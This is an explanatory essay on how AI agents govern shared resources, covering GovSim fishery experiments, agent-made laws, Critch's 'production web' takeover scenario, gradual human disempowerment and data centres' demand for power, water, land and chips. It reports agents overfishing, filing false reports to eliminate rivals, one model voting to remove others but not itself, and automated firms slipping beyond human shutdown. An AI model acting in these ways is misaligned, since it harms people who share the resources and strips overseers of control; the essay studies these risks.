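In the experiments below, an AI agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation and decides what to do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

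Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent. Most models never did, and many used up the resource in the first month. Agents overused the resource more when they could not talk to each other. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after the group had three months to establish a cooperative habit, the share of runs in which the resource lasted fell from 53 to 33 percent.

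Much of the failure in 2024 came from models not thinking ahead. They did better when the researchers told them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed that smaller models needed this hint and larger ones did not, and found that strong models could draw weaker ones in the same group into more restrained fishing. The lake is easy to manage. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a simple learning program, with no language model, that trains all five agents to take the same action. Each ends the year with 120 tons, the largest equal share the lake can sustain.

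Newer language models still have trouble when one member is greedy. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake of fish within two or three rounds. Social pressure did not prevent this, although two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. The groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better when a majority could vote to return the outsider's catch to the lake. Expelling the outsider was less effective.

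In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own laws, as Ostrom's volunteers had. Each agent needed seven tons of fish a round to live and could save any surplus. After fishing, agents could propose a law as a short computer program. The system tested the program before a majority vote and, if the majority approved it, ran it in every later round. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or remove a member. Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and several smaller models such as GPT-5.4 Nano, with five runs for each condition.

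When the lake could yield 50 tons a round and the group needed 35, all 12 rounds passed without starvation in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them. That gain could be chance, given the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the sustainable yield gradually fell to 28 tons, too little for five agents, laws raised survival only from 0 to 2.5 percent. A starting reserve of 100 tons raised it to 27.5 percent, mostly because agents shared the reserve and kept everyone alive. Letting the models reason at length before acting raised survival just as much, but there all the successful groups had removed members. Allowing one agent to pass laws alone raised survival to 15 percent.

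Farmers in New Mexico's Taos Valley use canals that resemble Valencia's. According to Cox and colleagues, they divide water by how much land each member owns when it is plentiful, but in a shortage they make sure every member has enough to survive. Most of Rehm's groups failed to agree on an equivalent rule in time.

### Ostrom's principles for software

Unlike a farmer, an AI agent can be copied. Suppose five companies each have one agent on the lake, and each agent has one vote and a quota of 10 tons. If one company adds five copies of its agent and the group admits them, the same 50 tons is split among ten members. That company then gets 30 tons and six of the ten votes, while each of the others gets 5 tons. Valencia avoids this problem because its water rights belong to land. A group of agents would need to assign quotas and votes by something just as hard to multiply, such as the person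 or company legally responsible for each agent. *Governance by Design* (2026), which applies Ostrom's principles to societies of agents, treats boundaries as a question of citizenship, meaning which agents count as members.

AI agents could also govern a commons better if they were copies of one another. If identical agents always made identical choices, none could gain by cheating the others, which is roughly how *Kant-Q* succeeds. But in each of the original GovSim groups, all the agents ran on the same model, and most groups still ruined the resource.

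Monitoring might be easier than it was at sea, since software can record everything it does, but speed is a difficulty. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, thought such systems were almost certainly already too fast for people to control, and described agents that are harmless alone but together push a system past a threshold. If a reservoir can spare 100 units a day and ten agents each draw 15, every agent may be within what looks like a safe limit, but together they take 150. The whaling bureau in Norway added up catches once a week, and agents that trade every second could do the damage between reports, so the monitors would have to be programs too. The success of self-governing groups was most closely linked to whether monitors answered to the users, and it is harder to hold a monitor to account if only another program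 can follow its work.

A fine deters a person who minds losing money, but whether it deters an agent depends on the agent's training and instructions. A penalty therefore has to reach the owner or undo the damage directly. Returning the catch to the lake worked because it did not depend on the offender's reaction. Expulsion has the further weakness that an owner can bring an expelled agent back under another name unless the group can reliably identify it.

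Agents can use enforcement to attack their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt simulated a fishery, a social media market and competing chatbot services, in which half the agents were badly behaved and any agent could report another. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. When the researchers told the bad agents to win at all costs, the fishery collapsed within three rounds because false reports had removed most of the agents. In the other two settings, models that had learned bad habits from unrelated training data, such as insecure code, also filed false reports against competitors. These models mostly reported accurately in the fishery, where a rival's overfishing harmed them.

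The most dependable remedy resembled Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Each agent had a score for reliability as a witness, which started at two-thirds, rose slowly with accurate reports and fell faster with each further false one. If the first false report counts three times as much as an accurate one, and the second six times, an agent needs six accurate reports to return to its starting score after one false report and 18 after two. This scheme ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests. Like any reputation, though, the score is useful only if the agent cannot start again under a new name.

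It is less clear how well agents would vote on rules. Rehm gave the same eight models versions of a law that removes a member. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the ballot named a member to be removed immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so most had understood it. Human voters may respond similarly, but with agents, whoever designs the ballot could change the result thousands of times a day.

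The principle that governments should let users make their own rules means something different when the users are AI agents. Ostrom's farmers and fishermen were citizens, so a government that respected their rules left power with some of its own people. If it gave a group of agents the same freedom, the group might have no one to speak for the public. Nesting small groups within larger ones is more promising, because agents could settle the details among themselves within limits that a human institution sets and can enforce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also argues for control from above the individual agent, on the grounds that any agent told to spare a shared resource soon loses out to agents that do not spare it.

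### Could people be members?

If AI agents come to take most of the water from a river, and they or their owners negotiate the rules, the people who drink from it could be members of the group, outsiders who live with its decisions, or just one more demand on the water. None of the fisheries described above had a human member. The agents in each fishery also worked at about the same speed and had roughly equal claims on the fish, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about a member who is slower and contributes less.

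People would have a real say only if their membership depended on needing the water, not on how much they produce with it. Votes would have to belong to people or the institutions that represent them, because if every agent had a vote, someone could outvote a town of a thousand people by starting 1,001 agents. New rules would have to wait long enough for people to read them and object, even if the agents could agree in seconds. People would also need their own gauge on the river, monitors they could dismiss, and a penalty they could impose without the agents' cooperation, such as shutting a pump. A rule like the one in Taos would give everyone enough water to live on before the group divided the rest.

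The principle that matches benefits to contributions is the most likely to fail first. It supports fairness among Ostrom's farmers, because someone who clears more of the ditch gets more water. But if it were applied strictly to members who can no longer contribute much, their share would shrink every year without anyone breaking a rule. The Taos system avoids this only in a drought, and only because members accept that everybody's survival comes first.

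Monitoring would probably weaken next, since people who cannot follow what the agents do cannot tell whether the monitors are honest. People's part in making rules could then become a formality. Cox and colleagues mention a Tanzanian village where every resident belonged to the assembly in charge of the grazing land, but the assembly had no effect on how people used the land. Formal membership may last longest, because the other members lose little by keeping a powerless member on the list.

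All of these conditions depend on the mutual vulnerability that Singleton and Taylor described. Farmers on a canal can hurt one another, and each needs the others to keep the ditch clear next year. Agents or companies that did not need people, like those in Critch's production web, would have no such reason to keep an agreement with people. People would then depend on the enforcement they had secured earlier, or on the agents' own values.

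Rehm's ballots provide a little evidence on those values. Models were reluctant to remove a fellow agent by name. Their support for removal fell by only 10 percentage points when they were told that the removed agent would die, but by 28 when they were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for 85 percent of its own removal laws when they applied to another agent and 3 percent when they applied to Qwen itself. This evidence comes from a few models voting on a simulated lake, and the results changed a great deal with the wording. But if they hold more widely, a written procedure would protect a human member better than an appeal to the harm of exclusion.

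The same ballots suggest how members might lose their place without anyone proposing to expel them. A rule could end the vote of any member whose contribution falls below some level, starting in ten years. It would name nobody on the day it passed, and Rehm's agents were far more willing to approve a removal of that kind. Members who wanted to stay would have to object when the group first proposed the threshold, while they were still above it.

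## How could competing automated companies use up what humans need?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a story in which automated companies ruin farmland, water and air that people need but the companies can do without. The AI agents in the fishery experiments, by contrast, all needed the lake they ruined. People in Critch's story are in the position of the outsider in the model fishery, who had no say. Critch wrote the story to show how humanity could die out because of AI without any one person, company or machine being the cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, includes it as one of two worked scenarios.

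### The production web

The story begins with software firms selling competing "management assistants" that study a company's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly, and it soon replaces some chief executives too. Companies that keep people in charge work more slowly and fall behind, so most of them automate.

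The most automated companies find they can close deals fastest with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Each firm buys what it needs from other automated firms and sells its output to them. Critch calls the group a production web because it can keep going without any outside company. Its members replace nearly all their workers and give them generous retirement packages.

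People have little reason to object, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies abandon banks as too slow and pay each other in digital currencies, so government auditors lose the records they relied on. Under American antitrust law, the main test is whether consumers are worse off, and they are not. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.

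By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their plants are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down and the companies no longer have to keep people content. Resources that are critical to humans but "non-critical to machines" run down until people can no longer survive.

Each company in the story aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible in its own industry, and none wants to hurt anyone. A company's actual goals, though, are whatever its software happened to acquire in training.

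### The same ending with different companies

Critch retells the story three times and changes who does what.

| Version | What companies automate first | Why governments fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies stop using banks, so auditors lose the trail |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Countries loosen their rules to attract the companies |
| 1d | Bargaining | The companies make themselves popular, and everything happens within about two years |

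In version 1c, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries demand less, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask officials to shut down the production web, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Version 1d is much faster. A firm promoting a digital currency releases free software for building organisations that make deals and hold money without human managers. Within five months, these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. One of them builds free houses, eventually 100,000 a day, and gives homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. In the second year, three of the organisations cover the land with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes six hours to assemble and leads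 to five more a day. If materials never ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen.

When one of the three pulls ahead, they avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Each then expands and fortifies its own sector as quickly as it can, in case the others attack later. Like the Indus treaty, the agreement settles matters between rivals and leaves out everything else. In the model fishery, an agreement between the fleets helped the outsider because the outsider also wanted more fish. These three organisations have no use for farmland or drinking water, so their agreement does nothing to preserve either. It doesn't slow their expansion, because each still fears the others.

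### A process that does not depend on who takes part

Critch says the four versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues regardless of who performs each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one person.

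In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It is self-correcting, because a company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that does not. Critch concludes that making one AI system safe, or closing one company, would not be enough, because another would take its place. He still wants AI systems to have strong preferences against marginalising people, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. He finds the same pattern in a war between two countries that have each promised to annihilate the other if their sensors report an attack. A false alarm starts the war whether computers launch the weapons or officers follow orders to launch them.

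The northern cod fishery fits the description well, since Canada's own fleet replaced the foreign trawlers. But "robust" here means only that the process survives the loss of a participant. CFC production would have survived that too, but it ended when a treaty changed what every country stood to gain from it.

One reader who admired the post objected that nearly all the stories assume companies always make the most efficient change, though a large firm can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. Another thought that the worst dangers came from AI systems with goals of their own and that the post drew attention away from those dangers.

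### Four steps to a closed loop

Critch retold the production web story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* classifies the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is responsible, and uses the story to illustrate harm that nobody in particular is responsible for. It cites the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped out over a trillion dollars in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

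In this version the software learns its goals by imitating business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Market share and status are relative, and in the model fishery, rivals who cared about relative position did the most damage. The outcome is also less certain. At best, people shut the web down and face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or die before organising a defence.

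Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who adopt it.
2. Control passes gradually from people to AI, because competing institutions work faster when they automate and prefer to deal with others that have done the same.
3. People cannot agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no reason connected with production or consumption to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

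The fourth step is incomplete, because a company with no reason to protect farmland might still leave it alone. A later scenario, in Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives companies a reason to convert it. In it, robots become legal persons and outnumber people as consumers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines pays better than growing food. People protest without effect, and most of those who remain starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

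Solar panels and wheat both need sunlit ground, so the conflict over land makes sense. None of the versions explains the loss of oxygen, which is harder to account for. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the air.

For the third step, Critch and Russell draw on the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate because oil companies interfere with the regulators. They also describe ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up as the trees' guards. Dependence has protected citizens when a system needed them, but people who need the system, as the ants need the trees, may have to tolerate it.

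*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an ordinary organisation could come to depend on an AI system that runs its logistics or finances. Its managers might have the legal right and the physical means to turn the system off, but not dare to because nothing else can do the job. The system would be easier to switch off if the organisation had backup systems, staff who remembered how to do the work, and rehearsed changeovers.

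### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose the protection that comes from being needed, even if the companies have ordinary goals and every AI system does what its users ask.

In the United States, consumers do about 70 percent of the spending, and pay for work has been around 60 percent of national income for more than a century. Most people can buy things because they can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. States could also have less reason to serve their people if machines replaced taxpayers and the soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their people and tend to listen to them less.

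Competition is the main force pushing institutions to replace people. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that competition would do this even in a society where everybody loved humans. Once a machine is the better surgeon, a hospital that insists on a human one looks reckless. The law adds to the pressure, because employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but have few such obligations for software. Expectations add to it too, because fewer people train for a profession they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover more likely.

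Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy thrives. AI systems compete with them for land, energy and raw materials, which raises prices. Markets may also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use. Entertainment could stay very cheap while food becomes unaffordable.

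Food can become unaffordable even if nobody's income falls. Suppose a family spends a tenth of its income on food. Its income grows by 3 percent a year, but machines' demand for land raises food prices by 10 percent a year. After 35 years the family earns nearly three times as much, but the same food costs its entire income. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out families who own land and would gain as its price rises.

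Duvenaud expects this shortage to come late. In the interview highlights Rob Wiblin published, he says life may be pleasant for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling, until some basic resource runs short. By then, others might see an acre that feeds one family as a waste, because the same energy could run millions of digital minds. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep some small income permanently.

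Other economists who study AI mention the same conflict but seldom analyse it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that a capable enough AI could then ignore human property rights. The rest of the paper assumes this does not happen, since taxes and benefits would not matter if it did.

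### Could the state or the culture correct the economy?

People normally expect governments to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain both. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons not to count on it.

The economy, state and culture influence one another, for good or bad. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and attitudes. A company enriched by AI could do the same.

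Using one institution to fix another can also weaken the first. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. In the terms used for the Jordan, they have a voice in the state but have lost the protection of being needed by it.

Finally, all three institutions face the same temptation at once. Companies want the profits of automation, states want an advantage over other states, and individuals want patient, flattering companions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that any one institution would remain sound enough to correct the others.

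The tobacco example also supports the opposite view. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and smoking fell a great deal. That took decades, though, and those governments still needed healthy workers and had to face voters.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism of the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that every feedback in it makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and the resulting conflict to change or reverse the course of events. This seems right as a criticism of the forecast, since fear of losing influence gives people a reason to act. It is a weaker objection to Critch, because later versions of his scenario include protests and the threat of civil war but assume that people lose.

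### How much has already happened

Most of the steps go beyond anything on record, some of them by a long way.

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies adopt AI because it is useful | Observed |
| Companies that keep people in charge fall behind | Plausible extrapolation |
| AI systems run whole companies | Plausible extrapolation from small trials |
| Automated companies prefer to deal with one another | Observed in financial trading, extrapolation elsewhere |
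| Materials, construction, power and transport form a loop without people | Plausible extrapolation, with no example yet |
| Regulators fall behind | Observed in some older industries, extrapolation for AI |
| States protect people less when they need them less | Plausible extrapolation from oil states |
| Economy, state and culture fail to correct one another | Assumption |
| People cannot stop the companies | Assumption |
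| The companies take the land and water that people need | Assumption |

AI agents now do much of the work in some software companies, but mostly for human managers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents acting alone. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. A later trial with newer models mostly stopped the losses. Far more capable models have come out since, but people stocked the shelves in both trials. Mines, building sites and freight also still employ millions of people, so the physical industries are the furthest from running without humans.

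The law is another obstacle, since many countries require companies to have human directors. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that such companies could accumulate resources until AIs control much of the economy. It answers that humans could still vote and regulate AI. This assumes that people would keep their political influence after the economy stopped needing them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

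Better measurements would help settle how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking three things that ordinary national accounts do not report: the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount these systems spend without supervision, and their share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital.

### Critch's forecast

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85 percent. He attributed 35 points of that to losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, and 50 to "industrial dehumanization", a slower process in which industries automate until they can sustain an economy without people. By these figures, even if people keep control of the first such systems, the chance of dying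 out through industrial dehumanization is about 77 percent. He expected the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

These are one person's estimates, and he did not derive them from a model. They rest on a different cause from the one in 2021. Critch now expects the AI systems to be largely obedient, but some of the people they obey will not mind if machines replace humanity. He guesses that between 1 and 10 percent of people will tolerate this, partly because he has met AI developers who do. Conversations with colleagues are a poor sample of the world, and he does not show that such a small minority could prevail over everyone else. He proposes strengthening industries that serve only people, such as farming and health care, and he runs a health care company himself.

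Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent in August 2025. He defined doom as the destruction of much of what people value, which need not mean extinction. He thought people would most likely lose some influence gradually and then the rest quickly, for example in a coup, so his figure is only partly a forecast of gradual loss.

Such numbers reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post that spread widely online. Leading researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 10 or 20 percent to far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the odds cannot be determined scientifically, and that some people who give them mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

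## Is AI production already competing with people for power, water and land?

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, already buy electricity, water, land and memory chips that people also want. The companies that own them sell services to people, so they are far from the closed loop of automated firms in Critch's story. But these companies can outbid households where supply is short.

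### Electricity

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 percent of world consumption. The agency projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3 percent. Its November outlook put the 2030 figure at about 1,000, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. World electricity use should grow by 5,400 terawatt-hours over the same five years, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. On the April projection, data centres would account for about 9 percent of that growth, far less than industry, transport and air conditioning together.

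The strain is mostly local, because companies build data centres close together. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these schemes will never open, since developers often apply in several places at once. But the UN's economic commission for Europe warned in Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026) that in many regions companies are building data centres much faster than utilities can extend the grid.

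Poorer countries compete with data centres less directly. In emerging economies outside China, about 85 percent of households endure very hot weather and fewer than 20 percent own an air conditioner, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the November outlook. Most data centres are in the United States, China and Europe, so these households seldom share a grid with them, but their utilities buy equipment in the same market. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and a utility in a hot country now has to wait behind richer buyers.

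A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills. Suppose a grid costs 100 million dollars a year to maintain and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents of fixed cost per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250 gigawatt-hours and the grid has capacity to spare, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to add power stations and lines costing 50 million dollars a year, the fixed cost rises to 12 cents. Existing customers gain if the additions cost less than 25 million a year. They are also protected from higher bills if the data centre pays for the additions.

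Electricity prices have risen in some places where demand grew and fallen in others. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that American states where electricity demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases than other states. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40 percent, partly because of data centres, and inflation-adjusted prices fell.

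Their data end before the sharpest increases in the region served by PJM, a grid operator that supplies about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available at peak times, and an auction sets the price. In July 2024 that price rose ninefold, because PJM expected much more demand and few new power stations. The grid's independent monitor attributed about 23 billion dollars, nearly half the total cost of three successive auctions, to existing and expected data centres. Households in western Maryland faced bills about 18 dollars a month higher from June 2025. Much of the money went to the owners of existing power stations.

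Regulators can change who pays for expanding the grid. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission ruled that large new data centres served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Developers then withdrew more than half of the 30 gigawatts they had requested. Many of those requests had probably been speculative, and without the rule households might have paid for lines that nobody used.

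Virginia has more data centres than any other US state. Its legislature's auditors found in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs under existing rates, but estimated that further growth could add 14 to 37 dollars a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. How much bills rise depends on whether Virginia's regulators revise the rates as quickly as companies build.

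### Water

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons this way in 2023, less than a tenth of 1 percent of what American irrigation consumes. The total is still under 1 percent of what irrigation consumes when it includes the water evaporated to generate their electricity.

In The Dalles, a town of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon, Google's data centres used 29 percent of the town's water in 2021, and their consumption had nearly tripled in five years. When a newspaper asked for the figures, the city sued to keep them secret, and Google helped pay its legal costs. The city released the records in December 2022 under a settlement. People living near the Hanford plant, upstream on the same river, also learned late what the plant was doing with the river, but the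 secret in The Dalles lasted only about a year and concerned ordinary water. Google had meanwhile agreed to spend 28.5 million dollars on the town's water system.

A company can avoid most evaporation by circulating the same water through a closed loop, as in a car radiator, and cooling it with fans or chillers, but this takes more electricity. In a hot, dry place, the company therefore chooses which scarce resource to use, water or electricity. It will usually choose the cheaper one, even if that is the one its neighbours are shorter of.

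### Land and local opposition

Data centres need very little land compared with farming. American solar farms produce roughly 100 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre, so panels covering 9,500 square kilometres would supply all the electricity the IEA projected for data centres in 2030. That is about 0.06 percent of the world's cropland, and the panels could go on land nobody farms.

People who live near a proposed data center site object to the noise, the power lines, the loss of open country and the effect on their bills. Opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in about three months in the spring of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes.

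In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data-centre complex that would have used city water. The developer went ahead outside the city with a design that uses much less water. In the same month a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of about 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield, where companies wanted to build up to 37 data centres. The judge ruled that the county had not given proper notice of its hearing, and the developers appealed.

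Elections can be too slow to stop a project. In November 2025 Georgia's voters, angry about electricity bills, replaced two members of the state's utility commission. Before the new members took office, the commission approved about 10 gigawatts of new supply, most of it for data centres.

Competition between AI companies has also led one of them to build before seeking permission. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months and powered it with gas turbines, near neighbourhoods where most residents are Black. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines operating without air permits in 2025. The county health department approved 15 of them that July. Other American developers are also turning to gas because grid connections are slow. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation at data centres by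 2030, mostly in the United States.

### Memory chips

The clearest shortage so far is in memory chips, which data centres, phones and personal computers all use. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI orders and long-term supply agreements now absorb about half of the available capacity, and that IDC, a market research company, expects no relief until late 2028. AI processors need a very fast type of memory that takes up about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so manufacturers who switch to it produce less memory overall.

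In December, IDC forecast that the average phone would cost 682 dollars in 2027, up 16.5 percent in a year (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC's August figures imply that the average was about 455 dollars in 2025 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*), so the price would rise by about half in two years.

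Shipments of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under 200 dollars in 2025, and IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Their share of sales would fall from about two in five to fewer than one in five. The loss of cheap models also exaggerates the rise in the average price, which would go up even if the remaining models' prices stayed the same.

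### Prices, votes and who has neither

In all these cases, both the winning and losing bidders serve people. The memory that a phone maker cannot get goes into a server that people use to answer questions or write software. In Critch's ending, by contrast, machines use the farmland and water to supply other machines.

High prices also bring new supply. Memory makers are building factories and utilities are adding power stations, whereas a high price for blue whales only gave the fleets another reason to hunt them. Memory chips are easier to replace than a river or a field, so the memory shortage is a poor guide to what would happen if machines bid for water or land.

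Still, people's needs count in a market only as far as they can pay. A family that can no longer afford a phone loses more than a company would by waiting a year for servers, yet the company gets the chips. The sale can raise total value, measured by what buyers are willing to pay, and still leave the poorest buyers worse off.

Residents have protected themselves mainly through political and legal pressure. A data centre that costs billions may need only a few hundred permanent workers, so its owner needs little from the people nearby except permission, which they can withhold. That protection stops at the border, as it does on Brazil's rivers. Ohio's commission can protect Ohio's households, but a phone buyer in Kenya has no vote, regulator or court that could influence the three companies in South Korea and the United States that make most of the world's working memory.

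### How far consumption could grow

Data centres currently use little energy on a planetary scale. They averaged 0.055 terawatts in 2025 and would average about 0.11 in 2030. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts in all, 25 times the roughly 0.8 terawatts of food energy needed to feed 8 billion people at about 100 watts each.

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Extra heat equal to 1 percent of that, about 1,200 terawatts, would add about 2.4 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface, compared with about 3.9 from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That much heat might eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 degrees Celsius.

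Human energy use would have to double about six times to reach that level. Data centres alone, starting from 0.11 terawatts, would have to double more than 13 times. At the IEA's projected pace of roughly one doubling every five years, this would take about 70 years after 2030. If they doubled every two years, it would take about 27 years.

Other limits would come first, and which one depends on the source of the energy.

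| Limit | Energy use at the limit, terawatts | Doublings from 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms cover an area the size of the Sahara | about 100 | 2.4 |
| Solar farms cover an area equal to all cropland | about 180 | 3.2 |
| Waste heat equals 1 percent of absorbed sunlight | about 1,200 | 5.9 |

With fossil fuels, carbon dioxide already limits energy use more tightly than waste heat does. The heat from today's energy use adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre. Human emissions of carbon dioxide add roughly 0.03 watts per square metre every year, and most of that effect accumulates.

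Land is the limit for solar power, since supplying 1,200 terawatts with it would take about 70 percent of the world's land. Solar panels add little heat because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, although dark panels on pale sand add some. Nuclear power, whether from fission or fusion, needs much less land but releases heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface, so waste heat could become its limit.

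Growth runs into shortages of chips, turbines, grid connections and local water long before it reaches any of these limits. Builders can relieve most of those shortages with time and money, but farmland is harder to replace. A hectare of solar panels yields about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth 30,000 dollars at 30 dollars per megawatt-hour, while a hectare of wheat brings in less than 1,000 dollars. The panels cost far more to install, but a solar developer can often offer the landowner more than a wheat farmer can.

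Solar panels have not displaced agriculture, because people want only a limited amount of electricity and generating it takes little land. Meeting humanity's entire demand of 20 terawatts with solar power would take an area equal to about a ninth of the world's cropland. The conflict in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario would arise only if demand for power grew to several times that level, faster than builders could find sites other than farmland.

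### Deserts, seas and orbit

Data centres are easier to move away from people than most industries, because they can send their product down a cable. In a desert they take no farmland and have plenty of sun, but they need a cooling system that saves water, and such systems use more electricity.

Data centres at sea can use cold seawater for cooling instead of river water. Microsoft sank a container with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and found two years later that they had failed an eighth as often as similar ones on land. The company has since dropped the project. Moving data centres to a desert or an ocean relieves local shortages, but a reactor that powers one at sea warms the planet as much as a reactor on land.

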